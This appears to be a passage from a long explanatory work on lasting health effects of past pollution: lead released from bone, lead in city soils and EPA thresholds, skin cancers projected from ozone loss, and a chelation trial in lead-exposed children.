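In an earlier study that Gulson and colleagues cite, 42 to 70 percent of the lead in adult women's blood came from their skeletons. For a woman with 2 µg/dL of lead in her blood, that is only 0.8 to 1.4 µg/dL, but it means she could still have lead in her blood while living in a perfectly clean environment.

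### Pregnancy and breastfeeding

A fetus needs calcium to build its skeleton, and a newborn needs more from milk. The mother's food does not always provide enough, so her body dissolves some of her own bone, which also releases the lead stored in it.

The Australian researchers took blood from 25 migrants every month during pregnancy and for six months after the birth. Fifteen of the women had a low calcium intake of about 500 milligrams a day, and ten received a daily supplement of 1,000 milligrams. In both groups, the amount of lead in the blood and the share of it from abroad were higher after the birth than during pregnancy. The amount alone would be harder to interpret, because a woman's blood volume grows during pregnancy and dilutes the lead. Dilution does not affect isotope ratios, so the rise in the foreign share is good evidence that the lead came from bone.

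Blood lead began to rise after the third or fourth month of pregnancy in the women with little calcium in their diet, but only at six to eight months in the supplemented group. The researchers estimated that the extra lead released from the skeleton averaged 330 micrograms in the low-calcium group and 145 in the supplemented group. Calcium may therefore protect the fetus to some extent, although the groups were small and may have differed in other ways. After the birth, neither calcium intake nor the length of breastfeeding made much apparent difference.

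Lead crosses from the mother's blood to the fetus and passes into breast milk, according to ATSDR. Popovic and colleagues write that mothers with more lead in their bones tend to have babies with more lead in their blood, in the umbilical cord and in infancy. A woman who grew up breathing car exhaust can therefore pass some of that lead to a child born after the ban.

Gulson and colleagues think lead may pass down more than one generation. For comparison, they also tested six women born in Australia and expected to find only Australian lead, but during pregnancy three of them had lead in their blood that looked European. Their mothers had migrated from the Netherlands, Poland and Russia. The simplest explanation is that each woman absorbed European lead from her mother before birth or through milk, stored it in her bones for decades and released it when she became pregnant. Three women are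 too few to show how often this happens, and another source of European lead could produce the same pattern.

### Menopause and osteoporosis

Oestrogen slows the breakdown of bone, so women lose bone faster when it falls at menopause. Some later develop osteoporosis, in which bones become thin and fragile. CDC also lists old age, broken bones, kidney disease, an overactive thyroid and long periods in bed among the conditions that increase the release of lead from bone.

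National surveys provide some evidence that menopause raises blood lead. *Lead and osteoporosis* (1988) reported that among 2,981 American women surveyed between 1976 and 1980, those past menopause had significantly more lead in their blood. Jackson and colleagues studied 2,671 women surveyed between 1999 and 2002, and used a substance in urine to estimate how fast the body was breaking down bone. Among women past menopause, the third with the fastest breakdown had 34 percent more lead in their blood than the third with the slowest, compared with a 10 percent difference among younger women. Women with osteoporosis also had higher blood lead.

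These surveys tested each woman only once, so they can't show that any one woman's lead level rose. Jackson and colleagues adjusted for age, smoking and other factors, but nobody had measured how much lead each woman had taken in over her life.

*Prospective Study of Blood and Tibia Lead in Women Undergoing Surgical Menopause* (Berkowitz, Wolff and colleagues, 2004) enrolled 91 women at a New York hospital who were about to have both ovaries removed, or had just had the operation, which brings on menopause at once. The median rise in blood lead over the next six months was only 0.4 µg/dL, or 0.7 among women who did not take oestrogen. Blood lead did not change significantly over the following year, and lead in the shin did not change significantly at any stage. Berkowitz and colleagues concluded that menopause does not release much lead from compact bone.

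The researchers might have found little for several reasons. Nearly 80 percent of the women took oestrogen, which slows bone loss, after the operation. The researchers measured lead only in the shin, although the spine was losing bone faster, and many of the shin readings were close to the lowest level the instrument could reliably detect.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. The women in New York started with a median of 2.5 µg/dL, so a rise of 0.7 is about 28 percent, similar to the 34 percent in the national survey. Both increases are large relative to the starting level but small in absolute terms.

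Popovic and colleagues' study of 108 women who had worked at a lead smelter in Idaho helps explain why. In 1994, at least 12 years after their exposure at work had ended, the women still had more lead in their blood than women from a nearby city. Each microgram of lead per gram of the former workers' shin bone was associated with 0.067 µg/dL of blood lead before menopause and 0.132 after it. For a woman with 30 micrograms per gram, bone would therefore contribute about 2 µg/dL before menopause and 4 after. The New York women had a median of only 6 micrograms per gram, for which the same rates give a rise of 0.4 µg/dL, the same as Berkowitz and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, given the oestrogen and the imprecise shin readings. Still, it suggests that menopause does release lead, and that the amount depends on how much the bones contain.

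Menopause might add a few tenths of a microgram per deciliter to the blood lead of the hypothetical woman from the busy road, who had 1 µg/dL at 50. A former smelter worker has more reason for concern.

### Bone lead and later disease

Some health problems are more clearly linked to lead in bone than to lead in blood. *A Critical Review of Biomarkers Used for Monitoring Human Exposure to Lead* lists high blood pressure, lower birth weight and, among construction workers, a decline in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It names kidney failure and gout as other likely consequences. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* (Mielke, Gonzales and colleagues, 2022) reports that adults' mental performance is also more strongly associated with lead in the shin bone than with lead in blood.

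These links have two possible explanations. Bone lead may still be causing harm, because it keeps entering the blood and reaching other organs. Or it may be mainly a record of harm already done, since someone with a lot of lead in their bones must once have had a lot in their blood. Clearing lead from the skeleton would not improve the person's health if the lead is only a record, but if it is still causing harm, the injury from the 1970s is getting worse. The isotope studies show that bone supplies lead to the blood, but not that the amounts released today are enough to cause disease.

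Stored lead might also harm the skeleton. Lead interferes with vitamin D, calcium absorption and the function of bone cells, so *Lead and osteoporosis* suggests that it could worsen osteoporosis. Bone loss would then release more lead, which would cause further bone loss. The hypothesis is plausible, but a survey that found higher blood lead after menopause does not test it.

The Idaho study shows how hard it is to establish such effects. The former smelter workers reached natural menopause at about 44 on average, compared with 52 for the other women. But the difference was not quite statistically significant, and nearly half of the former workers had had a hysterectomy, which left few natural menopauses to compare. Popovic and colleagues also suspect that the smelter preferred to hire women who could not have children, which would mean the two groups differed before any of the workers were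 exposed to lead.

### Lead in city soil

According to *Curtailing Lead Aerosols* (Mielke, Gonzales and Powell, 2019), cars in the United States emitted about 6 million tonnes of lead, of which about 10,000 tonnes fell on New Orleans.

Lead is among the least soluble metals in the environment, as the soil scientist Dan Richter explains in Joosse's *The Legacy of Lead in City Soils* (2024). Rain therefore carries little of it deeper into the ground. Nearly all the lead people have added to soil is still in the top 10 inches (25 centimetres), the soil that children touch and gardeners dig.

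Researchers measure lead in soil in parts per million (ppm), equal to milligrams per kilogram. Natural soil usually contains about 15 to 30 ppm. At 200 ppm, one gram of soil contains 200 micrograms of lead, as much as there is in all the blood of the three-year-old on the busy road. She would absorb only part of the lead she swallowed. In an experiment that ATSDR describes, adults who ate contaminated soil absorbed 26 percent of its lead on an empty stomach and 2.5 percent with a meal. Nobody has measured the figure for children, but it is probably higher.

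Durham, North Carolina, is one of the few cities where researchers can compare today's soil with that of the 1970s. Wade, Richter and colleagues (2021), in *Urban-Soil Pedogenesis Drives Contrasting Legacies of Lead from Paint and Gasoline*, collected about 1,000 soil samples there. The samples contained between 6 and 8,825 ppm of lead, with an average of 211, and half were between 50 and 200. Soil beside busier streets contained more lead, but streetside soil had less than in the 1970s. Schlesinger, in *Leaded soil*, compares 2,850 ppm in 1976 with 245 today, a fall of about 90 percent. The 1976 figure seems to come from a roadside sampled for a study of lead-tolerant plants, not from a survey of the city, so the true fall may have been smaller.

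Wade and colleagues attribute the decline in soil lead to erosion, mixing of topsoil with cleaner soil, and burial under new material. Some of the lead has moved downhill to floodplains, where up to 4 millimetres of sediment settles each year. A street can therefore become cleaner while the total amount of lead in the region hardly changes.

Some places can also remain badly contaminated while the average falls. Durham once burned its rubbish in neighbourhood incinerators, which produced ash containing lead, and later turned the sites into parks. Joosse describes one park where Richter's team sampled several acres near a children's play area. All but one of the samples contained more than 400 ppm of lead, and 12 contained more than 1,000.

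### Gasoline or paint?

Americans used about as much lead in paint as in gasoline, according to Mielke and colleagues, and lead from both ended up in city soil. In Durham the highest levels were within a metre of the foundations of houses built before 1978, when the United States banned lead paint for homes. The soil around older houses had more lead. That pattern suggests flaking paint, while higher levels beside busier roads suggest exhaust.

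Isotope ratios support this division. In *Legacy of anthropogenic lead in urban soils*, Wang, Wade and colleagues measured the ratio of lead-206 to lead-207 in soil from the Durham area. Soil next to houses averaged about 1.19, which matched old paint. The lead in streetside soil came mostly from a mixture of gasoline lead, which had a ratio of about 1.20, and lead that had settled from the air. The difference between the paint and gasoline ratios is small but measurable. In laboratory tests that imitate digestion, more than half the lead in the contaminated soils dissolved, so it could enter the body.

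The distinction affects how a place recovers. Wade and colleagues think erosion, mixing and burial reduce soil lead more along streets than beside houses. Old paint can also keep flaking into the soil, whereas cars stopped adding lead decades ago. A ban on leaded gasoline therefore does little for a child who plays beside a wall with peeling lead paint.

### The decline in New Orleans

Mielke and colleagues surveyed 44 New Orleans neighbourhoods three times, tracking lead in soil and in children's blood. In the typical neighbourhood, soil lead fell from 200 ppm around 1999 to 129 in 2006 and 82 by about 2015, while children's median blood lead fell from 5.0 µg/dL to 3.0 and then 1.4. Across the metropolitan area, median soil lead fell from 99 to 54 ppm and median blood lead from 3.6 to 1.2 µg/dL.

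Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city in 2005, between the first two surveys. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* attributes decreases in soil lead to the storm surge, which covered neighbourhoods with cleaner sediment from the coast. But soil lead decreased by similar amounts in places that did not flood, so the storm cannot fully explain the change. Mielke and colleagues suggest that some lead moved deeper and that worms and other soil animals helped to mix it in.

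Cleaner soil probably contributed to the fall in children's blood lead, because neighbourhoods with more lead in the soil also had children with more lead in their blood. But children's blood lead fell across the United States in those years, and the hurricane changed who lived in New Orleans, so cleaner soil may not explain the whole fall. The figures also do not show that any child recovered. The children were all six or younger when tested, so almost none of those in the last survey could have been in the first.

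The worst neighbourhoods improved too, but they remained contaminated. In the last survey, a quarter of the 44 neighbourhoods still had a median soil lead level of 256 ppm or more.

### Old lead in London's air

When soil that contains lead dries out, wind and passing vehicles lift its dust into the air, where people can breathe it before it settles again.

In *Strong evidence for the continued contribution of lead deposited during the 20th century*, Resongles and colleagues (2021) looked for this recycled lead in London. They collected airborne particles beside a busy road and on a roof between 2014 and 2018, about 15 to 20 years after Britain stopped using leaded petrol. The isotope ratios of the airborne lead matched those in road dust and topsoil. Using the same kind of mixing calculation as the studies of migrants, they estimated that 32 to 43 percent of the airborne lead came from old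 petrol, give or take about 10 percentage points.

London's air contained 500 to 600 nanograms of lead per cubic metre in the early 1980s, about 20 in 2000 and 8 beside the road in the summer of 2018, according to Imperial College London's *Lead from leaded petrol persists in London air despite ‘90s ban*. A nanogram is a thousandth of a microgram. On these figures, old petrol accounts for roughly 3 of those 8 nanograms, less than 1 percent of the early-1980s concentration. The air has largely recovered, but the isotope ratios had hardly changed in a decade, which suggests that soil and dust are still replenishing the lead. Resongles and colleagues think present policies are unlikely to lower the concentration much further.

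The estimate comes from only 38 air samples and a model with two sources. The isotope ratios of lead from different modern sources are becoming more similar, so the exact percentage is less certain than the conclusion that old petrol still contributes.

### How much lead in soil is too much?

EPA has changed its guidance on lead in soil twice since the start of 2024. A screening level is the concentration at which officials should look more closely at a property. A removal level is the concentration at which a property may need urgent action. Neither is automatically the target for cleanup.

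| EPA level for soil around homes | Before 2024 | January 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 400 ppm | 200 ppm, or 100 where there were other sources of lead | 200 ppm |
| Removal | 400 ppm | 200 ppm | 600 ppm |

The current levels come from EPA's *Residential Lead Directive for CERCLA Sites and RCRA Hazardous Waste Cleanup Program* (2025). EPA says that 100 ppm was below the lead levels already present in many cities and mining areas, and that using one number for both purposes gave officials no way to decide which properties to clean first. It now aims for cleanups that leave a child with no more than a 5 percent chance of a blood lead level above 5 µg/dL.

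Critics object mainly to the removal level. In a letter published by the National Center for Healthy Housing (NCHH, 2026), they warn that children living on soil with 200 to 600 ppm of lead will no longer get temporary protection while officials investigate. They want EPA to return to 200 ppm, or at least to 400. EPA's case for dealing with the worst properties first is reasonable, but it does not justify leaving children on moderately contaminated soil without cheap precautions in the meantime.

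Whether a neighbourhood counts as contaminated can depend on the threshold used. In Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, *Community-engaged analysis of soil lead contamination near a historical metallurgy facility* reports that 7.7 percent of soil samples exceeded 400 ppm, 57.2 percent exceeded 200 ppm, and 85.7 percent exceeded California's screening level of 80 ppm. The EPA had earlier investigated the area using the 400 ppm level, found 13 percent of samples above it, and called the contamination minimal.

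EPA's guidance covers only hazardous-waste sites, but lead is also common in ordinary gardens. Filippelli, Dietrich and colleagues (2024), in *One in Four US Households Likely Exceed New Soil Lead Guidance Levels*, analysed 15,595 soil samples, many of them collected by volunteers. Almost a quarter contained at least 200 ppm of lead, which is still the screening level after the 2025 revision. If that share held nationwide, about 29 million households would have soil at or above that level.

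The estimate is rough, as Filippelli and colleagues acknowledge. Two-thirds of the samples came from just two places, New Orleans and the area around South Bend, Indiana. The share above 200 ppm ranged from more than half in Chicago to none in Gainesville, Florida. These are also shares of samples rather than homes, and lead levels can vary greatly within a single garden. But researchers in several of the smaller cities deliberately sampled away from roads and old houses, which would make the national figure too low. Tens of millions of contaminated homes is plausible, but the data can't support a more exact figure.

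Replacing the soil at one home typically costs $10,000 to $30,000. For 29 million homes, that would be $290 billion to $870 billion, though Filippelli and colleagues put the upper end at $1.2 trillion. They recommend covering contaminated soil with clean soil or mulch instead, which is much cheaper and works immediately. But the lead would still be there, and anyone who dug through the cover could bring it back to the surface.

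## How many skin cancers will past ozone loss cause, and when?

Most of the skin damage from ozone loss has already happened, but most of the resulting cancers have probably yet to appear. The extra UV radiation peaked in the early 1990s and should be gone by the mid-2040s, while projections put the peak in extra skin cancers between the 2030s and the 2060s. These projections imply roughly two million extra cases by 2100 in the United States alone. That is a small share of all skin cancers. Even at the peak, ozone loss adds only about 5 percent to squamous cell carcinoma cases and 1 percent to melanoma cases.

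### From thinner ozone to a tumour

Ozone absorbs short UV wavelengths, known as UV-B, much better than longer ones, and UV-B does more harm to skin. *Effects of Ozone-Depleting Substances on Ultraviolet Radiation and Skin Cancer Rates* (2026), by Lee-Taylor, Hu and colleagues, models Australia and the United States. It estimates that in the early 1990s, the ozone at 35 degrees of latitude, roughly that of Memphis or Canberra, was 3 to 4 percent thinner than in 1980, and harmful UV at the ground was 4 to 5 percent stronger.

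UV-B can fuse neighbouring DNA letters in a skin cell. The cell repairs most of this damage, but if it divides first, it may copy a letter wrongly and pass the error on to its descendants. Most such errors are harmless, but a few help a cell multiply when it should not. UV also weakens the immune response that might otherwise destroy such cells (Neale, Lucas and colleagues, 2023, *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health*). In mice, researchers have prevented UV from causing cancer by stopping certain immune cells from migrating out of the skin.

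A surviving mutated cell can take decades to give rise to a tumour, because its descendants usually need further mutations before they grow out of control.

The common skin cancers are basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, together known as keratinocyte cancer. Melanoma is rarer but much more dangerous. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, a 2021 update from a UN panel, estimates that there were 4.0 million basal cell carcinomas, 2.4 million squamous cell carcinomas and 0.3 million melanomas worldwide in 2019. Melanoma killed about 63,000 people that year and squamous cell carcinoma about 56,000.

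The three cancers depend on sunlight in different ways. The risk of squamous cell carcinoma rises with the total UV a person has received. Basal cell carcinoma seems to depend more on intermittent exposure, such as sunbathing. Melanomas on the head and neck are linked to total exposure, but those on less exposed skin tend to occur in people with many moles. A projection based only on total exposure is therefore best supported for squamous cell carcinoma.

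### How much cancer does extra ultraviolet cause?

Lee-Taylor and colleagues used EPA's model of the health effects of ozone loss. It rests on the formula

cases ∝ (cumulative UV dose)^BAF,

where the dose counts each wavelength according to the harm it does. BAF is the biological amplification factor, the percentage rise in a disease for each 1 percent rise in UV dose. A factor of 2 means that 1 percent more UV causes about 2 percent more cases.

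Suppose a 60-year-old man spent 20 years under a sky that let through 4.5 percent more UV, and the other 40 years under an undamaged ozone layer. If he spent the same amount of time in the sun every year, his lifetime dose is higher by

4.5% × 20/60 = 1.5%.

For squamous cell carcinoma, with a factor of 2.6, his risk is multiplied by 1.015^2.6, a rise of about 4 percent. For melanoma, with a factor of 0.54, it rises by 0.8 percent. The last column of the table shows the range of results within each factor's stated error.

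| Disease | Amplification factor | Rise in cases from 1.5% more UV | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2.6 ± 0.7 | 3.9% | 2.9% to 5.0% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 2.1% | 1.3% to 2.9% |
| Melanoma | 0.54 ± 0.4 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 1.4% |
| Cataract | 0.21 ± 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.2% to 0.5% |

The man would get about the same extra 1.5 percent of UV from five or six more days of ordinary sun each year, or from living roughly 60 kilometres nearer the equator. That distance is scaled from an estimate by Lee-Taylor and colleagues that moving 4.5 degrees of latitude towards the equator from where the typical American lives adds about 13 percent to annual UV.

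### Who gets the extra cancers, and when

Because the formula uses cumulative dose, the extra risk persists after the extra UV has gone. The table applies the formula to people who reach 75 having had the same amount of sun every year. It uses a simplified version of the modelled path, in which excess UV rose steadily from zero in 1980 to 4.5 percent in 1995 and falls steadily back to zero by 2045.

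| Year of birth | Year they reach 75 | Extra lifetime UV | Extra risk of squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 1995 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 1940 | 2015 | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 1970 | 2045 | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 2000 | 2075 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 2030 | 2105 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

People who turned 75 in 1995, when UV was strongest, had spent only 15 years under the thinned ozone layer. The hypothetical woman from the busy road, born in 1970, will have spent 65 years under it when she turns 75. The extra risk at 75 is therefore highest around 2045 to 2055, half a century after the UV peak, when the ozone layer will have recovered.

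Lee-Taylor and colleagues used monthly ozone levels, local UV and real populations to project that the excess will peak several decades after UV did, at 4.7 percent for squamous cell carcinoma, about 1 percent for melanoma and 0.4 to 0.5 percent for cataract. The peaks are similar in Australia and the United States because, although ozone loss was greater at southern mid-latitudes, a larger share of Australians live nearer the equator, where the loss was smaller.

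Because skin cancers are common, even a small percentage increase means many more cases. EPA's *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020) projects that ozone loss will add about 24,000 basal cell carcinomas, 12,000 squamous cell carcinomas and 1,000 melanomas a year in the United States when the added cases of each cancer peak. Added melanomas peak in 2036. Added deaths peak at about 130 a year from melanoma and 60 from keratinocyte cancer.

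These yearly figures add up to roughly 2.2 million skin cancers if the excess climbs steadily from zero in 1980 to 37,000 cases a year around 2040, then falls steadily to almost zero by 2100. The same method gives about 11,000 deaths. For comparison, EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent 443 million skin cancers among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

EPA also projects about 5,000 extra cataracts (clouding of the eye's lens) a year at the peak. This is an upper bound because the projection starts from the number of cataracts of all three main types, and only one type, cortical cataract, has a clear link to UV.

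The largest numbers of extra cases occur among people born between about 1960 and 2000. People born earlier had less of their lives left when the ozone thinned, and fewer of them lived long enough to develop a cancer from it. People born later spend fewer years under thin ozone. In a 2021 study with the same model, Madronich and colleagues found extra cases in every generation born between 1900 and 2040, Hosansky reports. People born after 2040 should have none, according to ACOM, the US atmospheric research laboratory that helped to develop the model. But some people born earlier will still develop extra cancers after 2100, more than 50 years after the ozone recovers.

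Breaches of the treaty add to these numbers. In the 2010s, scientists found that one of the main CFCs, CFC-11, was disappearing from the air more slowly than it should have been, and they attributed part of the difference to unreported production. EPA estimated the consequences for several possible durations. If the extra emissions ended after 2019, they would cause about 25,000 additional American skin cancers by 2100. If they continued indefinitely, they would cause about 115,000. (Both figures use EPA's lower assumption about how many Americans have skin that is sensitive to UV.)

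### Estimates for other regions

Slaper, Velders and colleagues made an early projection in *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence* (1996). They assumed that countries would follow the treaty as amended in Copenhagen in 1992. They projected that ozone would reach its minimum around 2000 and that the excess of skin cancer would peak 60 years later, at almost 10 percent.

Later researchers replaced the simple ozone trends in that study with models of atmospheric chemistry and climate. In *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (2013), Van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues used one of these models to compare full compliance with the protocol to a world in which ozone and cloud had stayed as they were in the 1960s. They also found that extra skin cancers would peak around mid-century, but at a lower level of up to 4 percent of local incidence.

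| Region | Extra skin cancers per million people per year at the peak |
|---|---|
| North-east Australia | 170 to 200 |
| New Zealand | 100 to 150 |
| China | 90 to 120 |
| South-west United States | 80 to 110 |
| Mediterranean | 90 to 100 |
| Western Europe | 30 to 40 |
| Patagonia | 20 to 50 |
| Congo | −10 to 0 |

Australia and New Zealand are near the top mainly because many of their people have light skin and live long enough for a cancer to develop. Van Dijk and colleagues did not think the nearby ozone hole explained their ranking. They estimated that very dark skin cuts the effective UV dose to about one twenty-sixth of what light skin receives. The range for the Congo extends below zero because they also projected changes in ozone and cloud from global warming, which can reduce UV.

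The figures for the northern hemisphere are probably too low. In the climate model that van Dijk and colleagues used, northern ozone returns to its 1980 level between 2010 and 2020, about two decades earlier than WMO now expects. They acknowledged that ozone recovered earlier in their model than in others, and that a wider set of models might support the earlier study's range for Western Europe of 25 to 147 extra cases per million.

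As a rough check, EPA's projection of an extra 37,000 cases in a population of about 370 million works out to 100 per million, which is within the range for the south-west United States. The agreement is partly luck, because the two studies measure the excess from different starting points and cover different areas.

### Two sources of delay

Skin cancers lag behind UV exposure for two reasons. First, the risk depends on cumulative dose. Extra UV in childhood raises a person's total dose for life, but skin cancer is rare in the young, so the extra risk produces few cases until later. Second, a damaged cell takes time to become a detectable tumour, a delay called biological induction.

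EPA's standard calculation includes the accumulation of dose but not the time a tumour takes to develop. It counts a year of sun at age 70 as much towards a cancer at 71 as a year of sun at age ten. The delay that Lee-Taylor and colleagues report therefore comes entirely from the way dose accumulates, as they point out. If tumours also take decades to develop, the true peak will be later.

EPA tested how much later melanoma deaths could peak by counting only the UV that people received up to the age of 20. This moved the peak about 30 years, from the 2030s in the standard calculation to the 2060s, about 70 years after the ozone minimum. Early exposure may matter a great deal for melanoma, but ignoring all exposure after 20 is an extreme assumption, so the two dates are best read as limits.

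The equations that van Dijk and colleagues took from the 1996 study include both sources of delay for melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. They add up the contribution of each past year of exposure. Apart from a term for the dose accumulated by that age, a year's contribution to the number of tumours by age *a* is proportional to

dose in that year × (*a* − age at exposure)^*p*,

where *p* is 4.1 for melanoma and 3.5 for basal cell carcinoma. With *p* at 4.1, one year of exposure has produced about 17 times as many melanomas after 40 years as after 20. The equation for squamous cell carcinoma is different. It uses total dose and the person's age but takes no account of when the dose arrived, so it allows for slow development only through age.

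Some evidence supports giving early exposure more weight. Neale and colleagues describe a study in which sun exposure before age 25 was more strongly associated with basal cell carcinoma than exposure in adulthood. For squamous cell carcinoma, total dose seems to be a good enough guide to risk.

### How reliable are the projections?

The amplification factors are the weakest part of the calculation. Researchers derived them from American health data and from experiments on hairless mice. The original error for the melanoma factor was just ±0.02 because it covered only the statistical fit. Van Dijk and colleagues raised it to ±0.4, so the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.94.

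In EPA's model, squamous cell carcinoma is almost five times as sensitive to UV as melanoma. A Norwegian study, *The relationship between skin cancers, solar radiation and ozone depletion* (Moan and Dahlback, 1992), instead estimated that a 10 percent loss of ozone would raise melanoma by 19 percent in men and 32 percent in women, but squamous cell carcinoma by only 16 to 18 percent. If the Norwegian figures are closer to the truth, the projections understate cases of melanoma, the most dangerous of these cancers.

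Lee-Taylor and colleagues put the error for the whole chain, from CFC emissions to cancers, at close to a factor of two. Van Dijk and colleagues say their results could be too high or too low by up to a factor of ten, so the 30 to 40 extra cases per million in Western Europe could be as few as three or as many as 400. The narrow ranges in their regional estimates reflect only differences between places within each region. Most of the error would shift every region in the same direction, so their comparisons between regions and estimates of timing are more reliable than their totals.

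UV measurements are consistent with the projections but can't test them closely, because the projected fall in UV between 1996 and 2018 is only about 1 percent per decade. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* describes a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues of readings from 17 mostly unpolluted sites. The trends over those years were small or indistinguishable from zero.

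Cancer records are no better as a test, because other influences on skin cancer are much larger. Moan and Dahlback found that the rate of melanoma in Norway rose by 350 percent among men and 440 percent among women between 1957 and 1984. The annual dose of cancer-causing sunlight, which they calculated from ozone measurements, showed no upward trend, so ozone loss cannot explain the rise. Neale and colleagues report that in many countries over recent decades, people spent more of their ordinary days indoors, took more holidays in the sun, used sunbeds and stronger sunscreens, and had their skin checked more often.

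Australians live under about 24 percent more UV than Americans. By the formula, this should give them 1.5 to 2 times as much squamous cell carcinoma, but they have six times as much. Lee-Taylor and colleagues suggest that skin type, behaviour and diagnosis account for much of the remaining difference.

Their model also underestimated the number of melanomas in Australia, by about 30 percent for women and 50 percent for men by 2020. More screening is a likely explanation, since the model tracked melanoma deaths and keratinocyte cancers fairly well. But even that success is little evidence about ozone's effect, because those figures rose mainly as the population aged. An ozone effect of 1 percent would be undetectable with errors of 30 to 50 percent.

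EPA wrongly assumes that people's sun habits stay constant, but this affects the projected percentage excess less than the projected number of extra cases. The excess is the difference between two simulated populations with the same habits, one under thinned ozone and one under undamaged ozone. If everyone halved their time in the sun throughout life, both populations would have fewer cancers. A percentage excess such as 4.7 percent would stay the same, but a number of extra cases such as 12,000 a year would fall.

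Ozone loss very likely causes some extra skin cancers, because each link from ozone to UV to DNA damage to cancer has strong independent support. The number is much less certain. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation agency that took part in the 2026 study, says in *Ozone depletion has a small effect on sun related diseases* that ozone loss is unlikely to have much influence on future skin cancer rates. This is compatible with tens of thousands of extra cases a year in the United States, which already has around a million keratinocyte cancers a year.

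### Victims nobody can identify

A laboratory cannot show that ozone loss contributed to a tumour, because UV that passed through a thinned ozone layer damages DNA in the same way as UV that would have reached the ground anyway. It can often show that sunlight contributed, since many skin cancers carry a pattern of mutations characteristic of UV. With lead, by contrast, a chemist can sometimes tell old pollution from new by its isotopes.

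Measuring a patient's total UV dose would not show how much of it was due to ozone loss. Neale and colleagues report that the cells from which melanomas arise have more than 2,000 DNA sites that are unusually sensitive to UV, up to 170 times as sensitive as the average site. Doctors might one day use damage at these sites to estimate how much UV a person has received, but they would still need to know what the dose would have been without ozone loss. Ozone loss added at most about 2 percent to the dose of a 75-year-old, and a few extra days at the beach each summer could easily add as much.

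For any particular cancer, we can estimate only the probability that ozone loss caused it. Suppose that 1,000 women like the one from the busy road would have had 100 squamous cell carcinomas in their mid-seventies without ozone loss, and have 105 with it. The chance that any one of the 105 is among the extra cases is about one in 21. For a melanoma, it would be about one in 100. So ozone loss caused some of the cancers, although for each patient it probably was not the cause.

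The number of extra cases also differs somewhat from the number of people harmed. One person can have several skin cancers, which makes the number of people harmed smaller. But a lifetime count of extra cases also misses people whose cancers only come earlier. If extra UV causes a cancer at 70 that would otherwise have appeared at 78, the patient loses eight healthy years, but their lifetime number of cancers doesn't change.

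Lead and ozone loss also differ in how many people they harm and how badly. Leaded gasoline probably lowered the IQ of a large share of a generation by a few points, but few people lost many. Ozone loss slightly raised the skin cancer risk of almost every light-skinned person, but only a small minority will get a cancer because of it, and some of them will die. Neither these patients nor their doctors will know that ozone loss caused the cancer.

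## Can people who were exposed recover?

Some people can recover, depending on how the pollution hurt them. Doctors can cure most skin cancers that they find early, and adults lose lung function more slowly once the air is cleaner. No known treatment restores the abilities a child loses to lead, although extra teaching can make up for some of the loss, and young rats in stimulating surroundings seem to repair part of the damage. It is fairly accurate to say that the harm from childhood lead exposure is usually permanent, but there is less evidence that it would be permanent even with the right help.

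### A drug that removes lead from blood

The drug succimer binds lead in the blood so that the kidneys can remove it, a treatment called chelation. In 1991, US regulators approved it for children with at least 45 µg/dL of lead in their blood. Many more children had lower levels that could still impair their development, and nobody knew whether the drug would help them.

*The Effect of Chelation Therapy with Succimer on Neuropsychological Development in Children* (Rogan, Dietrich and colleagues, 2001) reports the only trial of succimer that has measured children's cognition. The researchers enrolled 780 children aged 12 to 33 months from run-down housing in four American cities, all with blood lead between 20 and 44 µg/dL. They randomly assigned 396 to succimer and 384 to identical-looking placebo capsules. Each course lasted 26 days, and children on succimer whose blood lead was still 15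 µg/dL or higher two weeks later took another, up to a total of three. The psychologists who tested the children did not know which capsules each child had taken.

Both groups also got vitamins and had their homes cleaned and loose paint scraped off. (The researchers had to recall one batch of the vitamins because it contained lead.)

The table shows average results for the two groups from *Do Children With Falling Blood Lead Levels Have Improved Cognition?* (Liu, Dietrich and colleagues, 2002), which left out 39 children tested in Spanish.

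| | Succimer | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Blood lead at the start (µg/dL) | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| Blood lead after 6 months | 19.7 | 20.8 |
| Blood lead after 36 months | 12.3 | 12.1 |
| Cognitive score at the start | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Cognitive score after 6 months | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| IQ after 36 months | 80.6 | 80.7 |

Succimer lowered blood lead, but only temporarily. One week into treatment, blood lead was 11 µg/dL lower in the children taking it than in the others. Their levels then began to rise again, probably because their bones were releasing stored lead. The difference averaged 4.5 µg/dL over the first six months and had largely disappeared after a year.

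Succimer did not improve test scores. At about age five, the children who had taken it scored 1.1 IQ points lower than the rest, after adjustment for small differences between the groups (95 percent interval from 2.6 points lower to 0.5 higher). Their parents rated their behaviour slightly worse, and they did slightly better on most of the tests for learning problems, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Dietrich and colleagues tested 647 of the children again at age seven, in *Effect of chelation therapy on the neuropsychological and behavioral development* (2004), and again found no benefit for cognition, behaviour or movement. The drug may have done some harm, since the children who took it grew about a third of a centimetre less over nearly three years.

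### What the trial could not show

When the later results came out, Dietrich said they showed that "neurological damage from lead poisoning is irreversible", according to the University of Cincinnati's *Study Shows Treatment of Lead-Poisoned Children Ineffective* (2004). That is a stronger claim than the trial supports.

Even if the damage were fully reversible, succimer could not have raised scores by much. Suppose it lowered a child's blood lead from 23 to 18.5 µg/dL, roughly the average difference over the first six months. On the curve from the pooled childhood cohorts, children with those two levels differ by

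2.70 × ln(23 / 18.5) ≈ 0.6 IQ points.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of three points. The confidence interval excludes a benefit of that size but just includes a benefit of half a point. The trial is therefore strong evidence against giving succimer to such children, but weaker evidence that a treatment removing much more lead would also fail. Rogan and colleagues acknowledge that the small difference in blood lead could explain their result, though they doubt that any other chelating drug would have done better.

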